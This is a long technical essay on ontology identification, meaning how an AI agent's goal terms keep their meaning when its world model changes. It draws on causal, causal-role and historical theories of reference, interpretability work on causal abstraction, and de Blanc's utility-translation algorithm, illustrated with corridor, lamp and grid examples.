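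The scoring method used in training may also affect what the output refers to. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.01 to a case that is in fact high risk, and then lowers it to 0.001. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, a common measure of error, but by 50% under log-loss. Training on log-loss therefore does more to discourage extreme errors, and Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which this might change the property that the output refers to. To choose between such interpretations, they adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson, which favors the theory of reference that gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. This is sensible for a classifier whose output people read, but less clearly right for an agent's goal, because the programmers want the agent to do something for them, and the most informative reading of its goal might not be the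 one they would want it to pursue.

Cappelen and Dever hold that facts about a system's history and surroundings can determine what its output is about, and that examining its internal computations won't reveal this. Their account is also difficult to use for an agent, because an agent's actions depend on those computations. Their example is a network trained to detect stop signs, which might instead respond to some complicated property of images that usually accompanies stop signs. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make such networks misclassify it. If an agent's utility function were the output of a similar diamond detector, the agent would make whatever set off the detector, even if the output referred to diamond. Similarly, the speaker in 1750 was referring to H₂O but would happily have drunk XYZ. For the history to affect what an agent does, the agent has to represent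 and search it.

### Keeping the chain intact

A term also has to keep its reference as the system changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a hedgehog. This new use of the name is causally connected to the French general but refers to the hedgehog. Similarly, an engineer who reuses an output labelled "diamond" for a new category changes what the label refers to.

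Cappelen and Dever describe several cases in which it is harder to judge what a program's output is about. Engineers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks and email a copy to Austin. Is the copy's output also about ducks? Another program converts a detector of Pacific black ducks into a detector of eider ducks by adjusting its weights to fit a description of an eider's colouring, without showing it any eiders. A cancer detector goes on adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better than doctors at detecting cancer, switch to a medically more useful category, or drift into tracking some pointless feature of blood chemistry. For each of these three outcomes, someone has to decide whether the detector's output is still about cancer.

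They find it quite plausible that many such questions have no answer yet and that the answers will depend on how people come to talk about these systems, perhaps over the next hundred years. That may be right about the meaning of the outputs, but it doesn't much help a programmer who has to decide now whether an updated agent still has its original goal.

They also discuss Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory, in which reference can shift. Villagers call a young man "Turnip", and he leaves. Many years later, they mistake a stranger for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the stranger, he becomes the dominant source of what they associate with the name, and the name comes to refer to him. This may be a good account of names, but it would be dangerous to apply to the terms in an AI's goal. If a diamond agent spent years handling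 cubic zirconia that it mistook for diamond, "diamond" could come to refer to cubic zirconia. Programmers who want the goal to stay the same should tie the term to its original samples.

Researchers could follow a term inside a neural network more easily if they began when the term first appeared. One proposal is to interpret the network while it trains. Researchers would put the training data in a known order, so that when pictures of cats came next, they could watch for a part of the network that starts to respond to cats. They would record what that part seemed to represent and use the record to interpret later versions of it. A second model could learn this work from human experts and take over when the network became too large for them. The hope is to understand the network while it is small and keep track of it as it grows. Some parts, such as those that detect simple edges, would be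 harder to catch as they form, and a sudden reorganisation of the whole network might break the link between a part and its earlier versions.

### What the designers would have to record

To use the historical rule, the designers would have to keep the original records, with the time, place and instrument for each, so that the agent can work back to the causes. The dates matter because if "diamond" means the same mineral as whatever stone is in a certain safe, the agent could replace the stone with quartz and then make quartz. Specifying the stone that was in the safe on the day of the baptism prevents this. The designers would also need contrast samples, a statement of $K$, a rule for choosing the link in the causal chain, and a fallback in case too many samples are of the wrong kind. They would need a log of every copy, retraining and reuse of the term, and would have to decide which of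 these preserve its reference.

Designers can do most of this for diamond, because they can collect diamonds, but they can't do it for something nobody has found yet. Kripke mentions that the astronomer Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. He had no sample to point to, so he could only describe what the planet did.

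## Reference by causal role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis extends Le Verrier's method from one planet to whole theories. Scientists who propose a theory often need new terms, and Lewis defines them all at once by what the theory claims their referents do.

Lewis calls the new terms a theory introduces T-terms and all other terms O-terms. An O-term can be about anything, observable or not, as long as people understood it before the theory existed.

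### Defining "temperature"

Suppose the temperature agent's first model contains a theory with three clauses:

1. Holding a body over a flame raises its temperature.
2. Two bodies that touch for long enough end up at the same temperature.
3. The higher a body's temperature, the higher the mercury stands in a thermometer touching it.

"Temperature" is the only T-term, and "flame", "touch" and "mercury" are O-terms. Lewis joins the clauses into one sentence, the postulate, written $T[t]$, where $t$ stands for "temperature".

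Next he replaces the new term with a variable. $T[x]$ then reads: holding a body over a flame raises its $x$, bodies that touch end up with the same $x$, and mercury stands higher the higher the $x$. A realiser is anything that makes this true. To claim that there is one, Lewis writes the theory's Ramsey sentence:

$$\exists x\; T[x]$$

The name comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that this sentence has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the postulate. It makes the same predictions about flames and mercury without using the word "temperature". The last step is the definition:

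$$t = \text{the one and only } x \text{ such that } T[x]$$

If a theory has several T-terms, the realiser is a list $\langle x_1, \dots, x_n \rangle$, and the $i$-th term names $x_i$. Interpreting all the terms together avoids the circularity of describing carbon by way of carbon dioxide.

Lewis's method is still a kind of description, but when used as a rule for an agent, it includes only clauses about causes and effects. It leaves out "Carbon atoms have no parts", which is about what carbon is made of, but keeps "Carbon can't turn into another element", which is about what carbon does and is false because of nuclear reactions.

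### Passing value to the realiser

The translation rule is that value passes to whatever does the old thing's causal work in the new model. If $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$ are the things in the new model that realise the old theory, the agent scores a new state $s$ by

$$U(\rho_1(s), \dots, \rho_n(s))$$

where $\rho_i(s)$ is the value of $\rho_i$ in that state. The programmers have to store the old theory along with the utility function, because a function that rewards 20 degrees contains nothing about flames or mercury. (De Blanc's algorithm also relies on how the old model behaves.)

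In classical physics, the mean kinetic energy of a body's atoms does what the three clauses require, apart from an exception about melting ice. Lewis argues that if the new physics implies that mean kinetic energy, and nothing else, satisfies $T[x]$, then "temperature is mean kinetic energy" follows from that physics and the definition of "temperature". Philosophers had usually treated the identity instead as a bridge law, an extra hypothesis that scientists adopt because it makes their theories simpler overall.

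The main attraction of this rule for an agent is that ontology identification becomes a deduction from the new model and the old theory, so nobody has to write a dictionary between them. Lewis gives the example of a machine whose internal states people know only by what they do. In one state, a certain input produces a certain output and moves the machine into another state. Someone who later learns how all the gears and currents work can deduce which physical arrangements those states are. The mechanical account has to be complete to rule out a second set of arrangements that would fit equally well.

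The old theory can be common sense rather than professional science. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis applies the method to common-sense psychology, which he calls a folk science. A goal about pain could therefore rely on everyday knowledge, such as that injuries cause pain and that people try to make it stop.

The rule also works when the temperature agent moves on to quantum physics. In classical physics, bodies that touch end up with the same mean kinetic energy per atom, but in quantum physics they often don't, because atoms keep some motion even at absolute zero, and light atoms in stiff bonds keep a lot of it. A carbon atom in a diamond at room temperature has, on average, well over twice the kinetic energy of an atom in the helium around it, yet no heat flows between the diamond and the helium. The quantity that does become equal is the rate at which a body's energy rises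 with its entropy. An agent that had replaced "temperature" with "mean kinetic energy" during its classical period would now think the diamond was far too hot, while one that had kept the three clauses could search again and find the right quantity.

### Near realisers

Melting ice doesn't get any warmer over a flame until all of it has melted, so the first clause is false. Strictly, nothing realises the theory, so "temperature" refers to nothing.

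Lewis accepts this verdict for phlogiston, whose theory was nowhere near true. If a theory is only slightly wrong, he suggests letting its terms name whatever comes nearest to realising it, "if it comes near enough". To do this, he would treat a slightly weaker theory as the one that really introduced the terms. In this example, the first clause might become "holding a body over a flame raises its temperature unless it is melting or boiling".

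Lewis doesn't say how near is near enough, so the threshold from the cluster rule remains, although irrelevant clauses can no longer push a good candidate below it.

Using the original theory also becomes harder as science advances, because the latest version may differ greatly from it. The agent could instead define its terms by whichever version it currently accepts. Lewis considers this option for scientists and notes that many changes, each too small to count as a change of meaning, could together change the meaning. A person may not mind if the meaning of "electron" gradually changes, but if an agent's goal is defined using that term, the goal would change too.

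### Multiple realisers

The three clauses also have too many realisers. They only mention temperatures being higher, lower or the same, so if mean kinetic energy satisfies them, its square root does too.

Lewis holds that the terms of a multiply realised theory name nothing. On the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's more permissive proposal, they name the parts of one unspecified realisation. Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope for a unique realisation. As a test between the two accounts, he suggests finding out whether people would call a theory true or false if they came to believe it had two realisations. If they couldn't decide, either account could be used to tidy up the language.

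Whether the choice of realiser matters to an agent depends on its goal. It makes no difference if the goal is to keep a room at the temperature where the mercury reaches a certain mark. But suppose the goal is to maximise the average temperature of two rooms, and the agent can have either one room at 10 units of kinetic energy and the other at 30, or both at 19. The first option has the higher average if temperature is kinetic energy (20 against 19), but the second does if temperature is the square root of kinetic energy (4.36 against 4.32). The agent could check whether the choice of realiser ever changes what it should do, and ask the programmers only when it does.

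The programmers could also exclude the square root by adding a clause, for example that equal rises of the mercury mean equal rises in temperature. But mercury doesn't expand perfectly evenly, so kinetic energy would then be only a near realiser. As Lewis points out, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations but more likely to have none.

A role can also have different occupants in different circumstances. On Lewis's account, a T-term names, in each possible world, whatever realises the theory in that world. Suppose an agent has to maintain a patient's level of a hormone, and it can alter the patient's cells so that they secrete another compound that does the same job in the same conditions. Doing this achieves the goal if "the hormone" means whatever plays the role after the change, but not if it means the compound that played it before. The example of the resident of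 12 Elm Street raised the same choice, but there the replacement was clearly a cheat, whereas the patient might be perfectly happy with the new compound.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what those relations are. Newman argued that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as there are enough of them. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so we can choose whichever pairs produce the structure we want.

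Suppose the programmers specify diamond only by its structure. There are some objects, and each stands in a certain relation to four others, in the repeating pattern of a diamond crystal. Let $A$ be the set of positions in the pattern and $R$ the set of pairs of neighbouring positions. The agent finds a beach with at least as many grains of sand as there are positions and assigns a different grain $f(a)$ to each position $a$. Then it defines the relation on the grains as

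$$R' = \{\, (f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) \in R \,\}$$

The grains now have exactly the structure of a diamond, and the agent hasn't moved any of them.

The same would happen to the theory of temperature if variables replaced "flame", "touch" and "mercury" as well. Lewis doesn't mention Newman, but he answers a related argument by John Winnie, who had announced a proof that no theory has a unique realisation. Winnie let some O-terms change their meaning for unobserved things, so that "bigger than" could mean the usual thing for pebbles and something else for atoms. Lewis insists that the old words keep their meaning everywhere. If a bond has to be something that makes one object follow when you pull the other, the grains of sand don't qualify. (Putnam later gave a similar argument by shuffling what words refer to, and Lewis's reply to that one depends on naturalness.)

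I think this is the right reply for human scientists, but it is harder for an agent to use.

Scientists can take "pull" and "touch" for granted, but an agent that has replaced its whole ontology has to find pulling and touching in the new model too. The programmers might rely on the agent's sensor readings and actions, but Lewis says he wouldn't be surprised if interpreting a theory using only observation terms led to trouble with multiple realisations.

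### Causal roles inside a neural network

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a neural network carries out an algorithm that people understand. The network is like the agent's new model, and the algorithm is like the old one. In the theory of causal abstraction, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map between them that preserves cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that amounts to

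$$\phi(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $\phi$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. An intervention $i$ changes the network, for example by holding some neurons at fixed values, and $\omega$ gives the corresponding change to the algorithm. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the altered algorithm.

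One example is a task with four inputs, where the goal is to decide whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, meaning both pairs are equal or both are unequal. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one neuron computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both turn negative results into zero. The two neurons have equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal. Together they represent whether the first pair is equal, because of what affects them and what they affect.

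Geiger and colleagues report, however, that earlier work found no groups of neurons matching this algorithm in a network trained on the task. They found a match only after rotating the space of the network's activations, so that each of the algorithm's variables corresponded to a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore have to allow some redescription of the network, and whether the network implements an algorithm depends on which redescriptions they allow.

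Matching behaviour under interventions isn't quite enough for a goal either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing that requires each variable to have its own separate part of the network. An agent meant to increase the amount of diamond has to identify which part of its model represents that amount.

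### What an unrestricted map can find

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if researchers allow any reversible redescription of each layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
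- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that replace part of the network's state with values it could have had on another input. Real inputs produce only countably many of the uncountably many possible activation patterns, so the map can encode everything about the input in each single number. When a researcher swaps in a number from another run, the resulting combination is usually one that no real input produces. The map can compute the answer the algorithm would give from this combination, then translate the combination into an unused activation pattern that makes the network give that answer. The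 map is then doing the algorithm's computation itself, much as the list of pairs did for the grains of sand.

The inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meanings throughout the proof. This is a problem for the plan to rely on sensor readings and actions, because fixing the meanings of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't determine what the states in between refer to.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and scored each one by how often the network, after a swap, gave the answer that the algorithm would have given. On the task with two pairs, linear maps scored much lower in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons of the pairs are no longer easy to find there. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that simply copies the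 first input, every type of map scored around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the maps weren't powerful enough.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training. The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, so it doesn't cover these results. They are separate evidence that a flexible map can supply an ability the network lacks.

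However, when Sutter and colleagues trained such a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### Restricting the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their largest language model, the linear map's score followed the model's actual performance during training much more closely than the non-linear map's did. But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position in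 the sequence. Linear maps could miss a variable like this altogether. More complex maps would find it, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable that the researchers were looking for. With a more expressive type of map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts maps more tightly, requiring those into and out of the simpler description to be linear and never make a vector longer. Such a map can't amplify a faint trace of information into something that looks important.

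Another option is to judge maps by how well they work on inputs that weren't used to find them. The test with new names did this, and some maps that had looked perfect failed. An agent would need a particularly demanding version of this test, because it will probably use its goal to judge plans unlike anything in its training data.

Accuracy alone can't be the standard, though. Suppose a network's "diamond" variable also responds to cubic zirconia in dim light. The concept "diamond, or cubic zirconia in dim light" matches the variable perfectly, while "diamond" matches it only approximately. If we always chose the most accurate match, we would never conclude that the network was mistaken. Geiger and colleagues argue that a network can misrepresent something only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because it is simpler. For an agent told to make diamonds, that choice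 determines whether dimming the lights over a pile of cubic zirconia counts as success.

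## De Blanc's method for translating a utility function

In 2011, de Blanc proposed an algorithm that takes an agent's old and new models and searches for the translation map $\phi$ that makes them behave most alike. The agent then uses the resulting $\phi$ to translate its utility function, which is not used in the search. Much later, machine-learning researchers began using a similar search to train maps between networks and algorithms.

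### Finite state models

The algorithm works on finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends only on the new state.

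Each action $x$ has a table of probabilities, $T^x$, whose column $j$ lists how likely each next state is if the agent takes $x$ in state $j$. Another table, $A$, lists how likely each sensor reading is in each state.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The old model's table for moving right is $T_0^R$, and its table for the sensor is $A_0$. Each of their columns contains a single 1, for the result shown here, and zeros elsewhere:

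| Agent's square | Next square if it moves right | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Left end |
| Second | Third | Neither end |
| Third | Fourth | Neither end |
| Fourth | Fourth | Right end |

The two middle columns of $A_0$ are identical because the second and third squares look the same.

The map $\phi$ is also a table, with a column for each new state that lists the probabilities of the old states. Multiplying $\phi$ by a distribution over new states gives a distribution over old states.

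### What the algorithm minimises

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to meet three conditions:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on the names of their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same except for the names, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

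De Blanc expects the last condition to matter in practice because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This is plausible for two corridors, but less so for classical and quantum physics.

Since an isomorphism can be reversed, the algorithm also looks for a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it may not be a true inverse. He then borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, in which two systems can imitate each other step by step. To imitate the new model with the old one, the agent translates the new model's state with $\phi$, applies the old model's version of the action, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The product of these tables, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$, should be close to $T_1^x$.

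Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a distribution $q$ does as a stand-in for the true distribution $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the true model is certain of an outcome and the imitation gives it probability $q$, the penalty is $\ln(1/q)$. That is 0 when $q$ is 1, about 0.69 when $q$ is one half, and infinite when $q$ is 0. For two tables, the algorithm adds up the divergences of the columns. It then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

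$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The sensor terms in de Blanc's printed formula are $\phi^{-1} A_0 \phi$ and $\phi A_1 \phi^{-1}$, instead of the $A_0\phi$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ used here. The printed products don't work, because $A_0\phi$ is a table of sensor readings and $\phi^{-1}$ only translates states. In the corridor, there are three readings and four old states, so the tables' sizes don't match. In his prose, de Blanc asks for $A_0\phi$ to be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to be close to $A_0$, which is what the corrected formula measures.

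In a 2011 discussion thread on the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asks why de Blanc chose this divergence, which changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. The sum as a whole is symmetric, though, because swapping the old and new models, along with $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$, only reorders its terms.

### Five squares instead of four

The agent now discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for $\phi$ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. The searches ended in several different places. The best result of ten runs gave this table for $\phi$, in which each column shows where one new square goes:

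| $\phi$ | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table for $\phi^{-1}$ shows where each old square goes:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
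| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one. The new middle square corresponds about equally to the old second and third squares.

The imitation is inaccurate. Suppose the agent moves right from the second of the five squares to the third. $\phi$ translates this into a move from the old second square to the old third. But $\phi^{-1}$ sends the old third square to the new third with probability only 0.283, and to the new fourth with probability 0.715. In the imitation, the agent therefore most likely jumps over the middle square, and the penalty is $\ln(1/0.283)$, or about 1.26. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because the agent needs three moves to cross the old corridor and four to cross the new one.

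De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the old squares, which each return to themselves with probability at least 0.85, but not of the new middle square, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours.

His agent wants to stand at the right end, so its old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by $\phi$ gives 1 for the right end of the new corridor and 0 for every other square. He considers this the most intuitive answer, but allows that someone might "stretch plausibility" and send the agent to the square just before the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected.

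He stops there, but the same $\phi$ will translate any other goal about the four squares:

| Old goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the second square | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Go as far right as possible (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.495 | 2 | 3 |

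An agent with the goal of standing on the second square still goes there if it can. But it would rather be sure of reaching the middle square than have a 50% chance of reaching the second square and otherwise get nothing, because 0.503 is more than 0.5. The 0.503 measures how well the middle square matches the old second square, but the agent treats it as a probability, even though it isn't uncertain about which square it would be standing on.

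The goal of standing on the third square translates more strangely, since the agent now prefers the fourth. The third square was one step from the right end of the old corridor, and the fourth is one step from the right end of the new one. If the programmers had counted from a door at the left end and put something valuable on the third square, the agent would stand in the wrong place.

Repeated translation can also distort the utility function. Suppose the agent later finds that the corridor had four squares after all. Because the formula is symmetric, $\phi^{-1}$ now takes the role that $\phi$ had before. The goal of standing on the second square is translated back into utilities of 0.851 for the second square and 0.142 for the third, although the agent has returned to its original model. The programmers can prevent this by keeping the original utility function and always translating from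 it.

### Sensors and motors as the terms already understood

The algorithm is a causal-role rule. In Lewis's terms, the old model is a theory about four unknown things, the hidden states $x_1$ to $x_4$. According to this theory, the agent sees the left end at $x_1$, moving right from $x_1$ leads to $x_2$, and so on. The names of the hidden states are the new terms, which the theory has to define. "Move right" and "see the left end" are old terms, which keep their meaning because de Blanc assumes the agent's sensors and motors never change.

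Nothing in the five-square corridor fits the old theory exactly, so $\phi$ picks out a near realiser. Lewis didn't explain how to measure nearness, whereas de Blanc's sum is a definite measure. But like the cluster rule without a threshold, the search always returns some translation, however bad.

The sum also contains weights that nobody chose deliberately. Every state counts equally, including states the agent will almost never be in. Every action adds its own terms, so if the agent had two buttons that both moved it right, moving right would count twice. The cluster rule had the same weakness, since a clause would count twice if programmers split it into two.

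The algorithm fixes the meanings of actions and readings, which blocks the simplest version of Newman's objection. This doesn't help with states that the actions and readings don't distinguish.

### Two states that look alike

Suppose a lamp is in a sealed room. The agent has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on, and no sensor in the room. The old model has the states "on" and "off", which always produce the same reading. The tables are

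$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\ 1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent's goal is for the lamp to be on. The agent then adopts a new model with exactly the same tables, but with the states named $p$ and $q$.

One candidate for $\phi$ matches $p$ with "on" and $q$ with "off", and another does the reverse. Swapping the states, pressing the button and swapping back has the same effect as just pressing the button, and both states look the same. Every term in the sum is therefore zero for both candidates, so both get the best possible score. The agent may end up wanting $p$ or wanting $q$, depending on the random values from which its search began, so two copies of the same agent could end up with opposite goals.

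Both candidates are isomorphisms, so de Blanc's second condition doesn't decide between them, and his first condition forbids the agent from using the names of the states. Averaging the two would give both states a utility of 0.5, and the agent would no longer care about the lamp. A record of the lamp's state at a particular time could settle the question. If the old model had the lamp on at noon and the new model has it in state $p$ at noon, then $p$ is "on". But these models have no starting state, and such a record is the kind of evidence that causal-historical reference uses.

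Perhaps an agent shouldn't have a goal like this. Under the standard definition, two states of a single model are bisimilar if they produce the same readings and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities, so "on" and "off" are bisimilar. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that merging states preserves a model's predictions exactly when those states are bisimilar. Simplifying the agent's model in this way would merge "on" and "off" into one state.

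*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay that cites de Blanc, builds this restriction into the goal. The reward depends only on what the agent could observe by interacting with the world, so states that no experiment can tell apart must have the same reward. A goal of this form makes sense in any ontology with the same actions and observations, so it needs no translation. Unlike a goal about sensor readings, it lets the agent care about things it isn't currently observing, as long as some experiment would reveal them. The essay expresses doubt that de Blanc's translation would always produce a reward of this kind.

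The restriction has a serious drawback, because it stops the agent from preferring one outcome to another when it can't observe the difference. The essay gives the example of a bodyguard robot that could save someone by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, it can't prefer a future in which the person survives. Similarly, the lamp may matter a great deal to somebody in the room with it, even though the agent has no way of checking it.

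### Evidence and smoothness

The search for $\phi$ uses only the two finished models, not the agent's reasons for changing from one to the other. Those reasons often include a translation. When physicists adopted special relativity, they learned that no velocity could exceed that of light, but they also learned how the new velocities combine and relate to accelerations. Similarly, the experiments that reveal a nucleus with six protons are experiments on carbon, so they link the old concept to the new one. An agent that records its reasoning could take $\phi$ from that record and might never need de Blanc's search. This wouldn't help an agent whose new model came from a fresh round of training, with no chain of reasoning connecting it to the old one.

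Another objection is that the translated utility can be a step function. Suppose the agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to go as far right as possible, so $U(x) = x$. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and $\phi$ sends each group of ten to one old position. The translated utility is constant within each group, so once the agent reaches position 90, it has no reason to continue to 99.

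De Blanc's $\phi$ can return probabilities, so the steps in the translated utility can be less sharp. In the corridor, the translated utility for going right rises at every square. But probabilities can't remove the last step completely. A translated utility is an average of old utilities, so no new position can score more than the old maximum of 9.

One proposed remedy starts with a prior over utility functions, which says how plausible each goal is before the agent looks at the old one. The agent then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility. If the prior strongly favours straight lines, the result is $(x - 4.5)/10$, which rises from $-0.45$ to $9.45$. No choice of $\phi$ could have produced this function, because some of its values lie outside the old utility function's range.

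Somebody has to choose the prior, which might favour goals that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. Smoothness would be a bad assumption if the agent had to stop just short of a cliff. The old utility function also doesn't always determine how to value something new. If the agent is risk-averse with a resource it knows about and then discovers another, its old goal doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new resource.

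A commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thinks the attempt to find an algorithm is "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems. That may be true, but writing the rule as an algorithm makes it easy to find cases like the lamp.

### Larger models and different bodies

De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and hoped that others would develop better ones. It applies only to finite state models and isn't computationally feasible for large ones. A model with a hundred true-or-false variables already has about $10^{30}$ states, and $\phi$ needs a column for each. He leaves open what to do about continuous states, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. He also suggests an alternative in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only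 some of its states, and generalises from those to the rest. (His plan was for programmers to translate the goal into a whole family of models before switching the agent on.)

Robotics researchers have since worked on several of these problems, usually in order to reuse skills rather than goals. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, train a neural network $G$ to translate states and another, $H$, to translate actions. A third network, $F$, predicts what happens in the second domain. Training reduces the difference

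$$\left\| G(x_{t+1}) - F\big(G(x_t),\, H(x_t, a_t)\big) \right\|$$

so that translating and then predicting gives the same result as waiting a step and then translating. This is close to de Blanc's bisimulation, but it works for continuous states, and for robots with different sensors or even a different number of legs. From video of a real robot arm making random movements, Zhang and colleagues learned to reproduce the arm's movements in a simulator, without any data that paired video frames with simulated positions.

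This flexibility constrains the map less. Zhang and colleagues train $F$ first and then freeze it, because otherwise $G$ and $F$ could learn to send everything to zero and score perfectly. Even with $F$ frozen, training $G$ and $H$ together tends to produce invalid translated states and actions that still score well under $F$. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to alternate between training $G$ and training $H$, starting from a reasonable guess for the actions. In Lewis's terms, once sensors and motors also need translating, no old terms remain with a guaranteed meaning.

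Symmetry also remains a problem. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) describes a method that lets an agent imitate an expert with a different body by comparing the distances between states. The method recovers the right behaviour only up to isometries, which are transformations that leave all distances unchanged, such as mirror reflections. Running it several times with different random seeds can produce the right behaviour, but someone then has to recognise it.

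*Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a three-by-three grid. An agent can only move up or right, and it earns 0.5 for finding a treasure and 1 for reaching the exit. The new model is the same grid with its squares numbered in binary. One map matches the best route in the new grid to the best route in the old one, and another matches it to a route of equal length that misses the treasure. Both maps have zero error if the test is only whether the moves correspond.

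Their solution is to use each map to translate the old estimates of how much reward will follow from each state and action, then check the results against the rewards the agent actually receives in the new grid. The error is 0 for the correct map and 1 for the other. This works for a robot that receives rewards in its new setting, but an agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards there until it has translated its goal. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, also compare pairs of models that already have rewards. They prove that their measure of distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first and last models in a series is at most the sum of the distances between successive models.

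People could supply the missing information. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider an AI that learns a person's values from their feedback, which depends on what the person believes the AI has done. They show that the AI can work with its own features instead of the person's if a linear translation from one to the other exists and is compatible with the person's beliefs about each observation. Nobody has to find the translation, but the feedback has to be varied enough to rule out other values that would explain it equally well.

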